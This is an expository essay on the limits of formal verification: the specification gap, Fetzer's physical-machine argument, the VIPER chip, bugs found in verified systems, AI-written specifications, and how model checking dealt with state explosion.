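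Long specifications are harder to judge. The critics' extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for downhill. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, went further in a letter to Communications of the ACM. Someone must encode a specification in machine-readable form before a verifier can use it, and Turner thought this encoding was "nothing more or less than a program", about as long as the program it described and just as liable to errors. He argued that a verifier could then show only that two encodings agreed, and he expected verifiers to become a historical curiosity.

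He was right about payrolls. The shortest way to state 3,000 unrelated pay rates is to list them, and a payroll program would contain much the same list, so a misunderstanding about one rate could easily end up in both. But he was wrong about specifications in general. A specification has to state only what the result should be, while a program also has to produce it. For example, "the same items in ascending order" specifies any sorting program, however complicated.

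Richard Hill, the statistical programmer who could not recall a case where a proof would have been useful, had a more practical reason for doubt. In his experience, adequate testing could find the serious bugs, and these were usually easy to fix, whereas a mistake in the specification often meant rewriting much of the system. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48% of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing programs. Enhancements for users took about 19% of all staff hours, while emergency fixes and routine debugging took about 8%. Proofs could have saved only the time spent on fixes and debugging. However, the survey measured programmers' time and not the harm that errors do to other people, and preventing that harm is the main reason for verifying something like a braking system.

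Maurer, who disagreed with the critics about almost everything else, accepted this distinction. He admitted that most verifiers, himself included, had long treated correctness as entirely formal, but wrote that this view had been obsolete for at least two years. People can prove that a program meets its specification, but they have "no way of proving what users want." He compared the bugs that remain in verified programs to the effects of union members working to rule, following every instruction to the letter. For example, a verified program might send a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it.

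### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because international tension was low, the system was new, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for.

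Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked whether a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm. Smith, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote the paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. The United States was then planning a missile defence that would need an estimated ten million lines of code. He answered that a proof would not have helped, and his argument has four steps:

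1. A computer acts in the real world, but on the basis of a model, which is a simplified description of that world.
2. Every model leaves things out, because a description that left nothing out would be too complicated to use.
3. A proof of correctness relates a program to a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model.
4. The proof therefore can't reveal that the model leaves out something important, such as the moon.

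Some traffic lights, for example, detect waiting vehicles by their metal, and a bicycle may not have enough. Someone could prove that the lights change for every vehicle the detector registers, but a cyclist it doesn't register would still be left waiting.

Smith thought computer scientists should call what such proofs establish "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", because the proofs show only that two formal descriptions agree. He imagined a program for splitting a number C into two factors, specified to produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves the program correct, tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. They then require that neither A nor B be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification too. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 would rule that out, but then no program could meet the specification when C is 7.

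People use common sense to fill gaps in each other's instructions. A contract for a refrigerator might state its temperature, volume and power consumption without mentioning that it should not fling projectiles when someone opens the door. A supplier would understand this, but a proof checker has no such background knowledge.

Smith wrote that people often discover these oversights while attempting a proof, even though the finished proof does not expose them. But he considered proof at best "added insurance" on top of experience with a system in its real setting, and he hoped a missile defence system would never get that experience. Simulation could not replace that experience, because the people who design a simulation also work from a model and can overlook the moon as easily as the programmers did.

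A clear specification can easily miss the danger, as a discussion on Usenet, an early internet forum, shows. In replies to *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois brought up a radiation machine that had killed patients. He believed that an operator had entered too large a number and the machine had emitted too much power. Johnson wrote that if he had been told never to exceed a certain power, he would have put a check in the one subroutine that turned the power on, and would then have known that the program could never request a fatal amount. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the machine, the Therac-25, disagreed. She said the machine had released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient. On her account, proving Johnson's property would not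 have prevented the deaths.

John McCarthy, the inventor of the programming language Lisp, suggested in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) that any program that interacts with the world should have two specifications. He borrowed a distinction from the philosophy of language between commanding someone to do something and getting them to do it. His example was a program that controls landings at an airport. The first specification covers the program's inputs and outputs, for instance that it clears an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. People can prove from the program's text that it meets this specification. The second is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios, pilots obeying instructions and all aircraft in the area using the system. Given a mathematical theory of all these, someone could prove that a program meeting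 the first specification also meets the second.

A theory of pilots is also a model, so Smith's argument applies to it too. But people who build one have to write down their assumptions about pilots, where others can dispute them.

### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

In September 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that proof would fall short even with a perfect specification. He held that algorithms are logical structures, so people can prove things about them, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, whose behavior people can learn only from experience. He concluded that a general and completely reliable method for guaranteeing what programs do was "not even a theoretical possibility."

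The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reports a summary of the argument by the verification researcher W. R. Bevier and two colleagues:

1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing the performance of programs.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which a machine cannot execute, but not for programs, which it can.
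3. There is therefore little to gain and much to lose from trying to guarantee that programs are reliable.

Fetzer accepted the summary, provided that the first premise described what supporters of verification believed.

Ten researchers denied holding the view that Fetzer attacked. In a letter printed under *Editorial Process Verification* in Communications of the ACM (March 1989), they called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and wrote that he had cited nobody who claimed absolute certainty about programs running on real hardware. Fetzer answered that the idea, if not the phrase, was in the works by Hoare and Dijkstra that he had cited. The editor in chief, Peter Denning, defended the decision to publish, saying that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and Fetzer had revised it four times.

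The main evidence about Hoare was his statement in a 1969 paper that people can in principle find all the consequences of executing a program from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, noticed that Barwise had quoted this without the words "in any given environment", and that Fetzer had criticised the passage without mentioning the omission. Barwise replied that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. But Hoare was clearer elsewhere in the paper, where he wrote that once people had established the correctness of a program, its compiler and the hardware, their confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". In 1986 he called computers mathematical machines and programs mathematical expressions, but added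 that all the actual evidence was against this. The first premise is therefore wrong about Hoare, although Barwise notes that two other commentators, John Dobson and Brian Randell, concluded that supporters of verification had oversold it.

Hardly anyone disputed the second premise if "guarantee" means mathematical certainty. Bevier and his colleagues replied that it was true of every science. An AND gate is a circuit that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. A physical gate does not always behave like that, but it comes close enough for the mathematics to be useful, and anyone who denied this would have to deny that physics could use mathematics at all. Barwise agreed, and thought that computers were easier to model than most things because people had designed them and knew how they worked. He blamed the quarrel on what he called the Fallacy of Identification, mistaking a model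 for the thing it describes. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, calls the mathematical object a "program" and what runs on a computer "code" to prevent this confusion.

Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, found a counterexample even to the strict version of the claim, that nobody can prove anything about a running program. If every possible behaviour satisfies a specification, a single step of logic proves that the running program meets it, and no hardware fault can make that false. But such a specification has no practical use, because it rules nothing out.

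The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because evidence can be valuable without being conclusive. Dobson and Randell wrote that a proof of correctness shows that certain kinds of error are impossible, and that people should treat it as evidence that a program will work. Fetzer soon said much the same. In his 1990 Usenet post he rejected proofs as the only, or even the main, method for assessing software, but had "no doubt" that they should be one method among several. He wanted more testing where lives were at stake. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him in defense of verification, found almost nothing in this to disagree with.

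Fetzer's argument survives as a list of things that can go wrong after a successful proof. McCarthy gave such a list: the machine may break down, its manual may describe it wrongly, the compiler or the proof checker may have bugs, and the specification may not be what the customer wanted. This list is roughly the trusted base. McCarthy added that people would be much better off if machine faults were the usual reason programs failed to meet their specifications.

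### What nobody had proved about VIPER

A British Ministry of Defence research station designed VIPER, a simple 32-bit microprocessor, for equipment whose failure could kill people. It had no interrupts and stopped whenever it detected an error. Its sales literature claimed that it was the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and a proof that the chip met it. NASA commissioned a review from Computational Logic, a company in Texas. *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) concluded that the evidence did not support the claim.

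The designers had described the processor at four levels. The top level gives the effect of each instruction, as a programmer would see it. The second divides an instruction into phases, such as fetching it from memory. The third describes the main blocks of circuitry, and the fourth describes the individual logic gates. A complete proof would have had to connect the top level to the bottom one.

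| Levels | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to phases | A proof by hand, then a machine-checked proof by Avra Cohn of Cambridge University | Cohn found errors in the description of the phases, which invalidated the hand proof. Her own proof was complete |
| Instructions to blocks | Cohn attempted a direct proof that bypassed the phases | Unfinished |
| Blocks to gates | Simulation with more than 6,000 patterns of input | Nobody proved that the patterns covered every case |

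Cohn's finished proof took six months and more than a million elementary steps. It played no part in the argument for the chip itself, because she later bypassed the phases. One error she found was in the description of the phases, where the check for illegal instructions examined the previous instruction instead of the new one. The chips did not have this fault, because the designers had written that description only for the proof.

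The unfinished step needed a formal theory of strings of binary digits, and nobody had yet written one for the proof assistant Cohn used. For example, at the top level, VIPER adds two 32-digit binary numbers by first extending each to 33 digits, and then keeps the last 32 digits of the sum. At the block level, it adds them without extending them and again keeps the last 32. The results must be the same, just as extra digits on the left of two decimal numbers don't affect the last digits of their sum, but proving this formally requires such a theory. Cohn gave her partial results to the designers, who read them through and saw no obvious errors.

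The specification also had gaps. It did not cover what happens when the memory fails to respond in time, although stopping in that case was one of VIPER's safety features. It defined addition as an operation on strings of binary digits without relating those strings to positive and negative numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a program adding two signed numbers gets the right answer.

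Brock and Hunt were not neutral, since they repeatedly compared VIPER with the FM8502, a processor their own group had verified. But Cohn had reached a similar conclusion, and the leader of the VIPER project, John Kershaw, admitted in a foreword to the report that the proof was incomplete. He remained confident in the design because of informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips. In 1989 his colleagues had also rechecked the lowest level of the latest version with a new tool, which confirmed everything except some circuits with too many inputs for it to handle.

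Kershaw also conceded Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device, because "ultimately physics makes its own rules." His team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into the correctness of the design. Two VIPER chips could run side by side and stop if their results differed.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, saw the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". It was partly that, since Kershaw's team counted simulation and careful reading towards a proof and the reviewers didn't. But Fetzer's argument doesn't explain what was wrong with the claim, because the missing steps were mathematical ones between abstract descriptions, and people could have completed them without knowing any physics. The specification argument fits better, since even a finished proof would not have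 covered the memory failure.

### Where verified systems have failed

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, went looking for faults in systems that did have finished proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even if some of them crash or messages get lost. The researchers reviewed and tested three verified ones, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

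- Eleven were in the layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. In Chapar, for example, duplicated network packets could make the data inconsistent.
- Three were in specifications. One of these did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once.
- Two were in the tools that ran the proofs.

They found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to stay consistent, which are very difficult to get right. The proofs had eliminated the errors they covered, and the remaining errors were in the trusted base. Some of these could make servers crash or return wrong results, so users would not have cared that the protocol was correct.

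The compiler tests with Csmith had a similar outcome. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. They found no wrong translations from CompCert's verified core, but they did find some from its unverified front end, the part that first reads and simplifies the C code.

They also found a mistake in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler sometimes produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 binary digits for that number, which can't go below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, so the proof was valid for the modelled processor even though the instruction was impossible on a real one. This is the kind of gap Fetzer described. The mistake did little damage because the assembler, which turns such instructions into binary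 code, rejected the number.

Neither study can show that no other bugs remain, or how many errors the same programmers would have made without proofs. But both found errors mainly outside what the proofs covered, which is strong evidence that the proofs worked within those limits.

### When AI writes the specification

The people who verified those systems had also thought hard about what to prove. AI can now write the specification, a model of the program and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus warn that errors in the specification and the program model can go unnoticed. Most of their evidence comes from other groups' tests.

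In one test, researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that runs on several machines and uses a protocol called Raft to keep them consistent. Claude returned essentially the description of Raft from the appendix of the original paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Descriptions by leading models scored almost 100% for correct syntax in these tests, but only about 46% for matching the real code.

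In another example, researchers deliberately gave an AI tool a false statement, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, and asked for a formal version. The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45. The tool declared x to be a natural number, although no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In a study of graduate-level mathematics, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. A second AI model used as a reviewer can also miss errors. In a study of program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

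These tests show that a successful check is weaker evidence about the specification when nobody has read it. Because they test formal descriptions, they don't measure how often software verified with AI fails in use.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to prove only a narrow property, such as "never crashes." This avoids most of the difficulty of finding out what users want, because hardly anyone wants a crash, but it leaves out nearly everything else they want.

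People can also test specifications. Trying the number 14 exposed the first mistake in Smith's factoring example. McCarthy recommended redundant specifications, which describe the same requirement in more than one way, so that a mistake in one description is likely to conflict with another. For models of existing programs, Tolmach and Klaus recommend differential fuzzing, in which a tester runs the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

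De Millo and colleagues warned in 1979 against assuming that verified software needs no testing. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs to have none. The critics called the danger the Titanic effect: the more firmly designers believe that a system can't fail, the worse the failure will be. VIPER's designers avoided this by making the chip stop when something went wrong.

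The gap between program and machine has a different remedy, which is to extend the proof downwards. A proof about compiled code, such as the ones for RISC-V programs, removes the need to trust the compiler. A proof about the processor's design can remove the need to assume that the processor follows its manual. According to Brock and Hunt, the group behind the FM8502 used a single logic for everything from the gates to a high-level programming language, and built a system with a verified assembler and compiler. They also allowed for resets and memory that takes any length of time to respond, which VIPER's specification had left out.

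Verifying a processor no longer requires the backing of a defence ministry. The University of Oxford reports that its verification of CHERIoT-Ibex, a recent processor design, began as a third-year undergraduate's project. The non-profit company lowRISC has since applied the same method to its regular Ibex processor, which is widely used in security chips. Verification cannot prevent a chip from wearing out, but running two chips side by side can detect many such failures.

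### How much of the criticism stands

Of all the arguments against verification, these two have held up best. No proof can cover the step from an informal need to a formal specification, and no future technique will change that. Fetzer was also right that a proof can't guarantee what a physical machine will do, apart from trivial cases like Ladkin's. But the Csmith results refute his original conclusion that there is little to gain from trying, and Turner's forecast that verifiers would be historical curiosities was also wrong. The claim that verification cannot cope with a long, arbitrary and always changing specification, like the one for the railway's payroll, remains untested.

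Neither argument shows that proofs cannot scale to large programs, because both problems also affect small ones. Smith's specification for factoring is one line long and was wrong at the first attempt, and a three-line program depends on its hardware as much as an operating system does. Size matters only because a longer specification is easier to get wrong and harder to check. The difficulty of stating the requirement matters more. People can specify a sorting routine in a few words, but they have no comparably short specification for a fair payroll or for an AI system that does no harm.

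## The argument that model checking would drown in states

To prove a program correct, someone has to work out why it is correct. In the early 1980s two groups found a way to avoid this for some systems by having a computer examine every state the system could reach. Edmund Clarke and his student Allen Emerson, then at Harvard, presented the method in May 1981 and named it model checking. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently developed essentially the same method in Grenoble.

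Clarke and Emerson partly agreed with the critics of program proof. In his chapter of Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008), Clarke recalls being "quite skeptical about the scalability of hand constructed proofs". Emerson told Wahl (2019), in *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with E. Allen Emerson*, that people were writing 15-page papers to prove half-page programs. In their 1981 paper, they argued that "proof construction is unnecessary in the case of finite state concurrent systems", which run several processes at once and have a limited number of states. But model checking soon met a scaling objection too. The number of states grows exponentially as a system gains components or variables, and this state explosion seemed likely to defeat any attempt to search them all.

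### Two processes and one printer

Suppose two processes share a printer. Each process is away (A), waiting (W) or printing (P). A process that is away can start waiting at any time, a waiting process can start printing if the other is not printing, and a process that finishes printing goes away. Only one process moves at a time. If the first letter stands for process 1 and the second for process 2, the system starts in AA and can move as follows:

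| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| AA | WA, AW |
| WA | PA, WW |
| AW | AP, WW |
| WW | PW, WP |
| PA | AA, PW |
| AP | AA, WP |
| PW | AW |
| WP | WA |

A model checker builds this table by starting from AA and following every move until it finds no new states. It reaches every one of the nine possible combinations except PP, so the two processes never print at the same time. The search proves this without anyone supplying an invariant.

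Another reasonable requirement is that whenever process 2 is waiting, it will eventually print. People write such requirements in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually" and which Amir Pnueli had proposed for concurrent programs in 1977. In the notation that Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, use, this one is AG(W2 ⇒ AF P2). A means "on every possible future", G means "at all times" and F means "at some time". The checker handles the inner part, AF P2, by marking states:

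1. Mark every state in which process 2 is printing, which gives AP and WP.
2. Mark any state whose next states all have marks, because process 2 will then print whatever happens.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Here step 2 adds nothing. AW can lead to WW, WW can lead to PW, and PW leads back to AW. Process 2 is waiting in all three states, so process 1 can print repeatedly while process 2 waits forever. The checker reports this loop as a counterexample. Clarke writes that some people use model checking only for its counterexamples.

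One fix is to let whichever process has waited longer print first. WW then becomes two states, one for each order of arrival, for a total of nine. When the checker repeats the procedure, it marks every state in which process 2 is waiting, so the requirement holds.

### How the states multiply

A system of n processes with k local states each can have up to k^n states. Ten processes like those at the printer, with three local states each, have up to 59,049 combinations, twenty have about 3.5 billion, and a hundred have about 5 × 10^47. Each extra bit of memory also doubles the number of possible states, so a program that stores only 250 bits can have about 10^75 states.

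Clarke and Emerson's first algorithm took time proportional to the square of the number of states, and Clarke doubts that it could have handled a thousand. By 1983 they and Prasad Sistla had an algorithm whose running time grew only in proportion to the number of states and the length of the formula. Clarke and Kurshan (1996), in *Computer-aided verification*, called the promise of this result "at best elusive". A single extra bit can double the number of states, and therefore the running time.

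Clarke's program EMC, which used the faster algorithm, could check about 100 states per second. A design with 40,000 states, roughly the largest it could handle, took around seven minutes. At that speed, the 3.5 billion states of twenty printer users would have taken more than a year, even on a computer with enough memory. But EMC was already useful for the designs it could handle, and Clarke's group used it to find previously unknown errors in several published circuit designs.

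### Who doubted it, and when

Most of the evidence about early doubts comes from the founders' recollections. Emerson wrote in the 2009 lecture that many people "felt it could not possibly work well in practice". He told Wahl that the idea confused people at first, and that once they understood it, they "hammered it for potential problems with state explosion". Clarke told Communications of the ACM that theoreticians had found the idea trivial and system builders had found it too theoretical.

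None of these accounts names a critic or quotes a published attack. The founders' memories also conflict on other points. Clarke recalls having the idea around a conference in January 1981 and then telling Emerson, while Emerson recalls explaining it to Clarke before Clarke left for that conference. Emerson also said that he had never had trouble getting funding and that the US National Science Foundation had approved every grant he applied for. So there were probably doubters, but they did not prevent the field from getting funding.

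Clarke himself was an early doubter. While working on his doctoral thesis, finished in 1976, he noticed that his results amounted to a primitive model checker for finite-state programs. He thought it "would not be practical" and dropped the idea.

Statements from around 1990 are better evidence because they were made at the time, but they come from people who were building such tools rather than dismissing them. In *What are the limits of model checking methods*, Graf, Richier and colleagues (1990) tried their tool on a real communication protocol and used the preliminary results to estimate how far the method could go. Gerard Holzmann (1991) gave a definite limit in *Protocol Validation*, writing that exhaustive search "unavoidably breaks down" beyond about 100,000 states.

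His reason was memory. A search has to store the states it has visited so that it can recognise them if they come up again. Computers typically had up to 10 million bytes, and a state could take 100 bytes, which leaves room for 100,000 states. He also showed how quickly a small protocol could exceed this. Suppose it has two processes, each with 100 local states, five variables that can take ten values, and a queue for up to five messages of ten kinds:

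- The local states give 100 × 100, or 10^4, combinations.
- The ten variables give 10^10.
- Each queue can have 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 different contents, so the two queues give about 1.2 × 10^10.

Multiplying these gives about 10^24 states. Checking them all at a million a second would take tens of billions of years. Holzmann pointed out that a protocol can usually reach only a tiny fraction of its possible states, but even small protocols often reached between 10^5 and 10^9.

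He still saw a use for automatic checking. In November 1980, he had found an error in AT&T's telephone switching software with an early checker. For protocols too big to search completely, he designed a method called Supertrace, which uses a formula to assign each state a position in memory and stores a single bit there to record that the search has visited it. With 10 million bytes of memory and a protocol of 800 million states, an ordinary search could cover 0.0125% of the states, while Supertrace could cover up to 10%. A second run with a different formula would raise this to about 19%. But the formula can assign two states the same position, and the search may then skip one of them and miss an error.

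Holzmann's limit was correct for checkers that stored each state individually and in full on the computers of the time. Larger memories have raised the limit, but they help little when the number of states grows exponentially. With 100,000 times as much memory, a checker could handle only about ten more printer users.

### Storing sets of states as diagrams

In the autumn of 1987 Kenneth McMillan, a graduate student of Clarke's at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a checker could use a formula to describe a set of states instead of listing them. In a system with 250 bits, for example, the formula "the first bit is 0" describes 2^249 states. This approach is called symbolic model checking.

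McMillan represented the formulas as binary decision diagrams, in a form Randal Bryant had developed. A diagram consists of tests on single bits, and each test leads either to another test or to a final answer. The tests come in the same order on every path. Clarke and Lerda's 2007 survey, also called *Model Checking*, describes how to keep a diagram small by merging any two tests that check the same bit and lead to the same places, and removing any test whose two results lead to the same place.

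Parity shows how much space this can save. The parity of a string of bits is odd if it contains an odd number of 1s, and even otherwise. For three bits, the diagram has five tests:

| Test | If the bit is 0, go to | If the bit is 1, go to |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 | Bit 2, even so far | Bit 2, odd so far |
| Bit 2, even so far | Bit 3, even so far | Bit 3, odd so far |
| Bit 2, odd so far | Bit 3, odd so far | Bit 3, even so far |
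| Bit 3, even so far | Answer: even | Answer: odd |
| Bit 3, odd so far | Answer: odd | Answer: even |

A complete table of results for 100 bits would have 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. The diagram needs one test for the first bit and two for each of the other 99, because all that matters about the earlier bits is whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. That makes 1 + 2 × 99 = 199 tests, plus the two answers.

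The checker also needs a diagram for the system's moves, with one set of bits for the state before a move and another for the state after it. By combining this with the diagram for a set of states, it can find every state from which one move can lead into the set. This lets it carry out the marking procedure from the printer example on enormous numbers of states at once. The time this takes depends on the size of the diagrams, not directly on the number of states.

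In 1990 McMillan, Clarke and their colleagues reported checking systems with more than 10^20 states, and other researchers later refined the method and raised the figure above 10^120. But 10^20 states can be numbered with only 67 bits and 10^120 with 399, while a real chip may have thousands of bits of storage. Emerson told Wahl that decision diagrams could handle 100, 200 or perhaps 300 state variables but "didn't scale beyond that".

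A few hundred bits were enough for some important designs. Futurebus+ was a standard from the engineering association IEEE for connecting the parts of a computer. Its cache coherence protocol had to prevent processors that kept their own copies of the same data from using outdated ones. Work on the protocol began in 1988, and all attempts to validate it had been informal. In the summer of 1992 Clarke's group built a precise model of the protocol and checked it with McMillan's program SMV. They found several previously unnoticed errors and some potential ones. According to Clarke, this was the first time anyone had used an automatic verification tool to find errors in an IEEE standard.

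### Why multiplication is different

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the tests. A diagram that determines whether two 32-bit numbers are equal needs 96 tests if it compares the first bit of each number, then the second bit of each, and so on. If it tests all the bits of one number before starting on the other, it needs more than 12 billion, because every possible value of the first number requires a separate path. Clarke and colleagues write that finding a good order is "quite difficult".

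Some functions have no good order. In 1991 Bryant proved that integer multiplication is one of them. When a circuit multiplies two n-bit numbers, the diagram for the middle bit of the result grows exponentially with n, whatever the order of the tests. A diagram for parity needs to keep only one fact about the earlier bits, but in multiplication the earlier bits change the effect of the remaining ones in too many ways for any short summary to capture. Bryant's proof does not depend on a conjecture about what computers can do.

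This bound applies to only one way of representing multiplication, and does not imply that multipliers cannot be verified. Clarke and Kurshan thought in 1996 that arithmetic units might remain beyond purely automatic methods of this kind, but also reported that new types of diagram could handle arithmetic and that researchers were combining model checking with automated theorem proving.

Another option is to leave out the arithmetic. In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998) used SMV to check a large part of the specification for TCAS II, a system that warns airline pilots of possible collisions. They wrote that symbolic model checking had succeeded with industrial hardware, but that nobody had applied it aggressively to software specifications. To keep the diagrams manageable, they allowed the results of nonlinear arithmetic, such as multiplication,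 to take any value. A safety property that holds for all values also holds for the correct ones. They checked a number of properties and called their work a "data point for optimism", but it did not show that the software in the aircraft followed the specification.

### Skipping orders and details

Decision diagrams work best when a system has a regular structure, as many circuits do. Concurrent software is usually less regular, and its processes run at their own speeds, so a checker has to cover a huge number of possible event orders. Partial-order reduction avoids much of this work. Two events are independent if either order leads to the same state. If ten processes each take one independent step, the steps can happen in 3,628,800 orders and pass through 1,024 states. When the property being checked does not depend on the intermediate states, a checker can follow a single order through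 11 states.

The difficulty is knowing which events are independent. Holzmann warned in 1991 that two processes which never communicate may still affect each other through a third, and that an accurate analysis might take more computation than a full search. But the year before, Antti Valmari and Patrice Godefroid had published safe ways to choose which orders to skip. Doron Peled added another in 1994, which Holzmann used in his model checker, Spin. The saving depends on how independent the processes are. Emerson recalled that a run could still take a day or several days.

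Symmetry can reduce the number of states even further. If a hundred printer users are interchangeable, a checker needs to track only how many are away, waiting and printing. That leaves 5,151 states, compared with about 5 × 10^47 if it tracks each user separately.

Clarke told Communications of the ACM that abstraction, which means leaving out details that do not affect the property being checked, was the most important technique. Engineers at Fujitsu used it on a communications chip that began to lose and duplicate data several seconds after it was switched on. Reproducing the fault by simulation would have taken hundreds of millions of cycles, and the chip, with about 111,000 logic gates, was too big for SMV. Masahiro Fujita describes in Clarke and Kurshan's article how his colleague Ben Chen built a smaller model that left out unrelated circuitry and narrowed the data paths. SMV then took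 less than half an hour to find a sequence of more than 50 clock cycles after which the same address appeared twice in a queue.

Chen had to decide for himself what to leave out. Abstraction refinement automates much of this decision. Suppose a program adds items to a buffer with room for 1,000, and checks before each addition that the buffer is not full. To prove that the buffer never overflows, a checker might proceed like this:

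1. Replace the 1,001 possible counts with two values, "empty" and "not empty".
2. Search the simplified system. It has a path to an overflow, because "not empty" includes a full buffer and the model has lost the result of the program's check.
3. Try the same path in the real program. The program would have stopped before the overflow, so the counterexample is spurious.
4. Use the spurious counterexample to refine the model, in this case by dividing "not empty" into "partly full" and "full".
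5. Search again. There is no path to an overflow now, so the property holds.

The last step is valid because the simplified system can do everything the real one can, and possibly more. Any property that holds on every path of the simplified system therefore holds on every path of the real one. The checker needed three values for the count instead of 1,001.

Robert Kurshan of Bell Laboratories had developed an earlier version of this method for circuits. Engineers there used it to check whether buffers in a digital television decoder chip could overflow. They gave the tool a rough list of the parts of the design that probably mattered, and it adjusted the model automatically. After about 90 seconds it found an overflow that took 2,000 clock cycles to occur. After the engineers corrected the design, the tool searched 2.5 million states to prove that the buffers could no longer overflow. The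 full design had an estimated 10^30 states.

### Looking for errors within a fixed number of steps

In the late 1990s Clarke's group developed bounded model checking, which gives up the attempt to cover every state. The checker asks whether the system can go wrong within k steps, and turns this into a logic problem for a SAT solver. If *start* describes the initial states, *move* the possible moves and *bad* the error, the formula is:

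start(s₀) and move(s₀, s₁) and … and move(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and bad(sₖ)

Any solution gives a sequence of states that leads to the error. If there is no solution, the checker increases k and tries again. To find a process that waits forever, it looks for a path that returns to an earlier state. In the original printer example, it would find the path AA, AW, WW, PW and the move back to AW when k is 3.

Clarke and colleagues mention a circuit with 9,510 latches, each storing one bit, which could therefore have about 10^2,863 states. The formula had 4 million variables and 12 million conditions. The solver took 69 seconds to find the shortest path to an error, which was 37 steps long. Clarke told Communications of the ACM that his group could find errors in many designs with 10^10,000 states. In bits, the reported sizes compare as follows:

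| Method | Number of states | Bits needed to number them |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit search with EMC | about 40,000 | 16 |
| Decision diagrams, 1990 | over 10^20 | 67 |
| Decision diagrams, later | over 10^120 | 399 |
| Bounded model checking | 10^10,000 | about 33,000 |

The last row describes a weaker result than the others, because finding no error within k steps does not rule out one at step k + 1. For a simple safety property, the checker can stop once k is as large as the number of steps needed to reach the most distant state. But this number is hard to calculate and can be exponential. If a circuit fails only when a 64-bit counter reaches its highest value, counting up from zero, the error is 2^64 − 1 steps away. Clarke and Lerda write that the known limits are often so large that the check becomes intractable before it can prove anything.

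Researchers have added other ways to complete the proof. One is induction, which checks that the property holds at the start and that every move of the system preserves it, just as every pass of Hoare's division loop preserves the loop's invariant. If some move could break the property, a person or program has to find a stronger property that every move preserves.

### Which systems still explode

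Clarke and colleagues write that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case if P is different from PSPACE. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class it can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Most experts believe that PSPACE contains problems outside P. If they are right, no checker can handle every system efficiently, and the critics' main premise is correct.

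Model checking proved useful in practice for several kinds of system, contrary to the argument's conclusion. It succeeded earliest with the control logic of digital circuits and with communication and cache coherence protocols. Sifakis attributes the quick success with hardware to how easily people can derive an exact finite model from a circuit's design. Model checking later worked for some software, including the Windows device drivers that Microsoft checked with SLAM, a tool that uses abstraction refinement. Clarke called SLAM probably the most successful software model checker, but "hardly a general-purpose" one.

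Systems that depend on continuous quantities are harder to check. A clock that can show any real number has infinitely many states, although for many timed systems researchers can group these into a finite number of regions. If a system also includes physical motion described by differential equations, checkers usually have to approximate the sets of states it can reach, which takes a lot of computation. Sifakis wrote in 2009 that nobody knew how to build faithful models of software and hardware running together. Even for a single node in a wireless sensor network, engineers relied on simulations and physical prototypes.

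Dividing large systems into parts had also worked less well than he had hoped. Checking one part separately requires assumptions about how the others will behave, and finding these can take as much work as checking the whole system. The seL4 team had a similar problem with their entangled kernel. Checking a design for every possible number of components is impossible in general, though Emerson said that for cache protocols it is often enough to check systems up to a certain size.

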